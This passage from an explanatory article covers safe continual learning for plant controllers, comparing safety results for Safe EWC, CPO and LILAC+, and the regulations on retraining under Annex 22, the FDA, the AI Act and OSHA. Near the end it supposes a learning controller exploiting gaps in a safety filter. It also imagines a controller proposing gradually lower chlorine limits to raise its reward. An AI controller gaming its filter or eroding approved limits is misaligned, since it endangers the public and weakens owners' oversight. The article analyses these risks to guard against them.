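Here θᵢ is one weight of the network, θᵢ* is its value at the end of an earlier task, Fᵢ estimates how much the weight mattered for that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing a more important weight therefore brings a larger penalty. Coursey and colleagues' variant, Safe EWC, also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. For the running robots, each step above the speed limit adds 1 to this cost. For the arm, the cost is the tilt of the mug in degrees. Forgetting is the performance a robot has lost when it returns to an earlier task, divided by the performance it had gained by learning that task.

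| Algorithm | Runner: cost | Runner: forgetting | Four-legged robot: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PPO) | 7,368 | 0.24 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| Built for limits (CPO) | 496 | 0.59 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Built for memory (PPO with EWC) | 6,423 | 0.24 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.18 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC looks best on the running robots. Its lead over CPO is clear on the four-legged robot, but on the two-legged one it is smaller than the variation between runs. On the arm, Safe EWC nearly stopped doing the tasks, which would itself reduce spills. The arm's costs also varied too widely to rank the algorithms reliably. For the standard algorithm, the standard deviation was more than twice the average.

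For a plant, the timing of the violations matters more than the ranking. All the algorithms that Coursey and colleagues plotted for the running robot broke the speed limit more often just after a change, although the limit stayed the same. CPO's violations jumped when the arm first moved from the tap to the button, and again the second time it returned to the button. CPO had learned to avoid tipping the mug only while closing a tap. A plant that takes a pump out for repair and puts it back should expect something similar from a learning controller, and could run the fallback controller for the first hours after each change.

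Another variant protected only the weights associated with low-cost behaviour, but this did not keep the running robot's behaviour safe. The variant's cost on that robot was 6,294, close to that of ordinary EWC.

In the experiments, changes are abrupt, the learner is told when one happens, and the limit is soft, meaning it has to hold only on average. Pumps, by contrast, wear gradually, and the learner isn't told. Coursey and colleagues expect gradual change to be easier to adapt to but harder to detect. The experiments tested only algorithms without a filter. Coursey and colleagues conclude that no existing method solves the problem, even for soft limits.

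### Limits that move with the conditions

Tomashevskiy's system, LILAC+, lets the constraints adapt as well as the policy. It estimates the current conditions, forecasts the next ones, and adjusts the limits in three ways:

- It tightens particular thresholds, such as the gap to the car in front, when it expects denser traffic.
- It divides the speed at which conditions are changing by the speed at which the controller has recently managed to adapt. If this ratio, ρ, is above 1, it tightens the limits further.
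- It turns what remains of a safety budget into a limit for the next step.

The last of these uses the formula

limit = (B / N) × 1 / (1 + α·R + β·max(0, ρ − 1))

where B is the remaining budget, N the number of steps left, R the predicted risk, and α and β are settings. In the ammonia example, a works with a budget of 14 for the last ten days of the month could allow 1.4 a day. If rain is on the way and α·R is 0.25, the limit for today falls to 1.12, which saves some budget for the storm.

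Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ in a simulation of a car merging onto a motorway while traffic density, traffic aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. The test compared LILAC+ with an unconstrained learner and one with fixed limits, over 30 runs each.

| Method | Average violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

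Fixed limits removed 97 percent of the violations. Adapting the limits, as LILAC+ does, removed about two thirds of the remaining violations but reduced the reward by 8 percent. Stricter fixed limits might have done as well, but the comparison doesn't include any. However, LILAC+ kept slightly less clearance than the system with fixed limits, so it was not simply more cautious all the time.

The simulation made one hard task easy, because the part of LILAC+ that detects current conditions reads them from the simulator. A works has to infer them from its sensors. Tomashevskiy also states that the safety argument holds only under five assumptions:

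- The estimates and forecasts of conditions are accurate enough.
- The constraints correctly express what safety requires in those conditions.
- The split of the budget into step limits is valid.
- At least one permitted action, or a workable fallback, always exists.
- Conditions do not change too far within the forecast period.

The second assumption is the hardest for a plant with an approved SOP, because LILAC+ changes the limits the owner signed. A workable compromise is to let software tighten a limit but never loosen it beyond the approved value. The chlorine residual limit could then move anywhere below 0.25 without a new signature. The owner should also approve a lowest value for this limit, because a ceiling on chlorine that drops too low leaves bacteria alive.

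### Why companies freeze the model

Retraining changes a controller's weights, so earlier test results describe a version that no longer runs the plant. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so learning from July's data can change what the controller does in January, and nobody will see the change until then.

Better average performance does not remove this problem. Suppose version 1 handles 980 of 1,000 test situations correctly and version 2 handles 990. If version 2's ten errors are all new, it fails in ten situations that version 1 handled correctly, while the operators have learned to watch for the twenty that version 1 got wrong.

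Each new version therefore needs fresh validation, and frequent retraining makes validation weaker. Suppose one candidate version in ten is unsafe, and the test wrongly passes one unsafe version in 100. With four versions a year, the chance that an unsafe one gets through during the year is about 0.4 percent. With a new version every night, it is about 31 percent. If engineers keep using the same test cases, they will also gradually choose training methods that suit those cases. BCOOLER's daily retraining at the cooling plants was acceptable partly because a breach there only made a building warm.

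A frozen model can still go wrong when people change its use. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used a model to rate the seriousness of incidents. The model's training data came from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. The model looked for words such as "sterile", did not find them, and rated every incident there medium or low, including some that should have been high. The quality team approved each rating separately, and nobody noticed the pattern until someone compared several months of ratings. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the model at a site it was not trained on.

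### Why some researchers would never freeze it

Behdin and colleagues argue that a controller should keep learning after deployment whenever it still has a reward signal and its environment is too complex for it to reach an optimal policy. They don't consider a fixed policy the safe choice, because as the environment changes, the policy either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks.

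Their best evidence comes from two companies. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used people's reactions to retrain the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The retrained model showed 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Lyft matched drivers with passengers using a system that kept learning as it ran, and estimated that this brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

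These are real deployments, much larger than any plant trial, but the stakes are very different. A programmer ignores a bad suggestion within a second, and the system trains on that reaction. Operators at the sewage works learn about the bacteria from a weekly laboratory test, after the water has reached the river. Lyft also validated its system with long experiments that alternated between the old and new policies, and its engineers wrote that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself.

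Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the reward signal exists and can be trusted, and they note that a failing sensor can corrupt it. On the night when dirt blocked the chlorine analyser, a frozen controller would have overdosed until someone intervened. A learning controller would also have trained on the false readings, and might have kept overdosing after a technician cleaned the tube.

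They add that continual learning may let a controller adapt to new regulations. This is a slow and uncertain way to update a numerical rule. An engineer can change a filter's limit from 0.31 to 0.28 in a minute, and the filter will apply the new limit to the next command.

Part of the disagreement is about who starts an update. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a form of continual learning if the system decides when to retrain, but object if people decide. A plant with management of change deliberately leaves that decision to people. Behdin and colleagues' advice to monitor continuously, keep a fallback policy ready and rehearse changes in development is useful whether the system or a person decides.

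### Letting a filter carry the guarantee

A filter seems to let the controller learn while the procedure stays fixed. Tomashevskiy argues that if at least one permitted command exists, and the filter replaces every other command with a permitted one, then the command that reaches the plant satisfies the constraints. This argument does not depend on how the controller chose its proposal, so the company could validate the filter once, freeze it and let the controller learn behind it.

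For a simple limit on commands, such as the mask on pump starts, this is right.

To enforce a limit on the state of the plant, the filter depends on a model that becomes less accurate over time. A learning controller makes this problem worse because it is rewarded for finding whatever the filter allows. Suppose the filter wrongly permits 1 percent of unsafe situations. A frozen controller that seldom visits them may run for years without trouble, but a learning controller that finds they save electricity will visit them every day. Engineers who estimated the filter's error rate with the old controller cannot assume the same rate for the new one.

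The filter also enforces only the rules written into it. A controller could stay within every limit and still learn to switch valves needlessly or produce water that only just passes. Companies can reasonably let a controller learn behind a filter when the filter's rules are simple, any harm they don't prevent is small, and someone regularly checks the filter against the real plant. Otherwise, the controller needs its own validation.

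### Where regulators draw the line

The strictest text is *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a body of medicines inspectorates, published it in July 2025. It applies to AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only static models, in which "all parameters have been finally set", and states that models which learn during use should not have critical roles. It also excludes models that may give different outputs for identical inputs, including large language models.

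The draft does not forbid retraining, but the company has to document any change to the model, the surrounding system, the process or the physical objects that the model examines, and either test again or fully justify not doing so. It must also monitor the model's performance and check whether the inputs still resemble those it was approved for, since even a changed lamp above a camera can make a frozen model less accurate. The developers must not see the test data, and the company has to record how many times it has used them. That record would expose the reuse of the same cases every night.

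The ban may still be changed or dropped. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments by February 2026, and at that time it expected a final text by the end of the year. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of inspectors, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters were considering whether to classify uses by impact and risk rather than by type of model.

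EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), it asked the experts how a company should validate an adaptive model, how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model is retrained or drifts, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. Representatives of industry and professional associations were to lead all six topics on the open day, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), and the drafting group planned to review the contributions in private the next day. Bhandari's column, dated 4 November 2026, still describes Annex 22 as a consultation draft, so the exclusion of adaptive models is still a proposal.

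Since the end of 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance allows plans for both automatic and manual updates.

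These plans do not apply to factories or sewage works, but a plant could copy the idea. A plan for the chlorine controller might allow retraining once a month on the past year's data, with the same inputs and the same limits. The new version would replace the old one only if it passed 400 cases approved by the SOP's owner and needed no more corrections from the filter than the old one. The owner would in effect have approved a procedure for changing the controller. Such a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and a bad version that passed its tests would go into service.

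Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act sets a similar rule for systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before approving it, but under the AI Act, providers of infrastructure systems carry out the assessment themselves, so the quality of the plan depends more on the company that wrote it.

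The management-of-change rule for American chemical plants, paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992 and does not mention learning. Before a change, the company must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Affected workers need training before the changed process starts up. OSHA's non-mandatory guidance lists computer program revisions as equipment changes and experimentation as a cause of technology changes. Retraining a controller or trying a new pump speed could therefore require a review.

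The paragraph exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. Whether a retrained network qualifies depends on that specification. If it requires only a network trained on plant data, almost any version would be exempt from review. A specification that sets out the required behaviour, with tests, would make the exemption meaningful, although OSHA might still not accept it for software that changes every minute.

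| Rule | Learning in use | Retraining between approvals | Changing the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Not in critical uses | Evaluate, then retest or justify not doing so | Evaluate the effect on the model |
| FDA plans for medical devices | Allowed as far as the approved plan describes it | Allowed within the plan | Outside the plan, the usual rules on changes apply |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Allowed if determined in advance and documented | New assessment if the modification is substantial | New assessment if it substantially modifies the system |
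| 29 CFR 1910.119(l) | Not addressed | Review, unless it is a replacement in kind | Review, then training |

### Learning that proposes new rules

Software can also try to infer unwritten rules from people's behaviour. In 2020, Scobee and Sastry proposed a method that assumes people pursue a known goal fairly well, and infers constraints from the actions they avoid even though those actions would help them reach it.

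Suppose operators at the inlet well want to save electricity and can run the pumps in three ways. Judging by cost alone, they should choose plan A 50 percent of the time, plan B 30 percent and plan C 20 percent. In 20 recorded decisions, they chose B twelve times, C eight times and A never. If a hidden rule forbids A, the expected shares of B and C rise to 60 and 40 percent. That makes each recorded decision twice as likely and the whole record 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely, so the program infers that A is forbidden.

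The inference cannot tell why operators avoid Plan A. The plan may flood a cellar down the road, or it may use a pump that used to rattle and that nobody has gone back to since a mechanic replaced the bearing in 2015. In the second case, the inference would turn a habit into a constraint that the controller could never test. The calculation is also invalid if the operators were never trying to save electricity.

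The program can also miss real rules that operators habitually break. If the night shift regularly lets the well rise to 3.1 metres, the program will not find a limit at 3.0. It will also miss rules that everyone has kept because nobody had a reason to break them, and these may include the most important ones. For example, starting a pump against a closed valve saves nothing, so the fact that operators never do it is not evidence that it is prohibited.

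An inferred constraint is therefore best used as a question for the operators and the rule's owner, such as "Why does nobody use plan A?" If there is a good reason, the owner can add the constraint to the SOP. Until someone answers, the cautious course is to treat the constraint as provisional and keep every written limit in force, even if nobody appears to follow it in the logs.

Likewise, when a controller proposes to relax a rule, the rule's owner should approve the revision. The FDA has already insisted on human approval in medicines manufacturing. *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports a warning letter to a company that had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. The letter requires an authorised member of the company's quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation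 from an AI agent. According to the article, the FDA has not explained how thorough this review must be.

The incident ratings at the packaging site showed that a signature on each proposal is not enough. A controller that saves chlorine by running closer to the bacteria limit could propose a slightly lower minimum dose every month, each time with a clean record to support it. The owner should see all past revisions, the original reason for the limit, and the commands that only the new rule would allow. Because the controller's reward goes up when the owner agrees, someone outside the team that runs it should check the evidence first.
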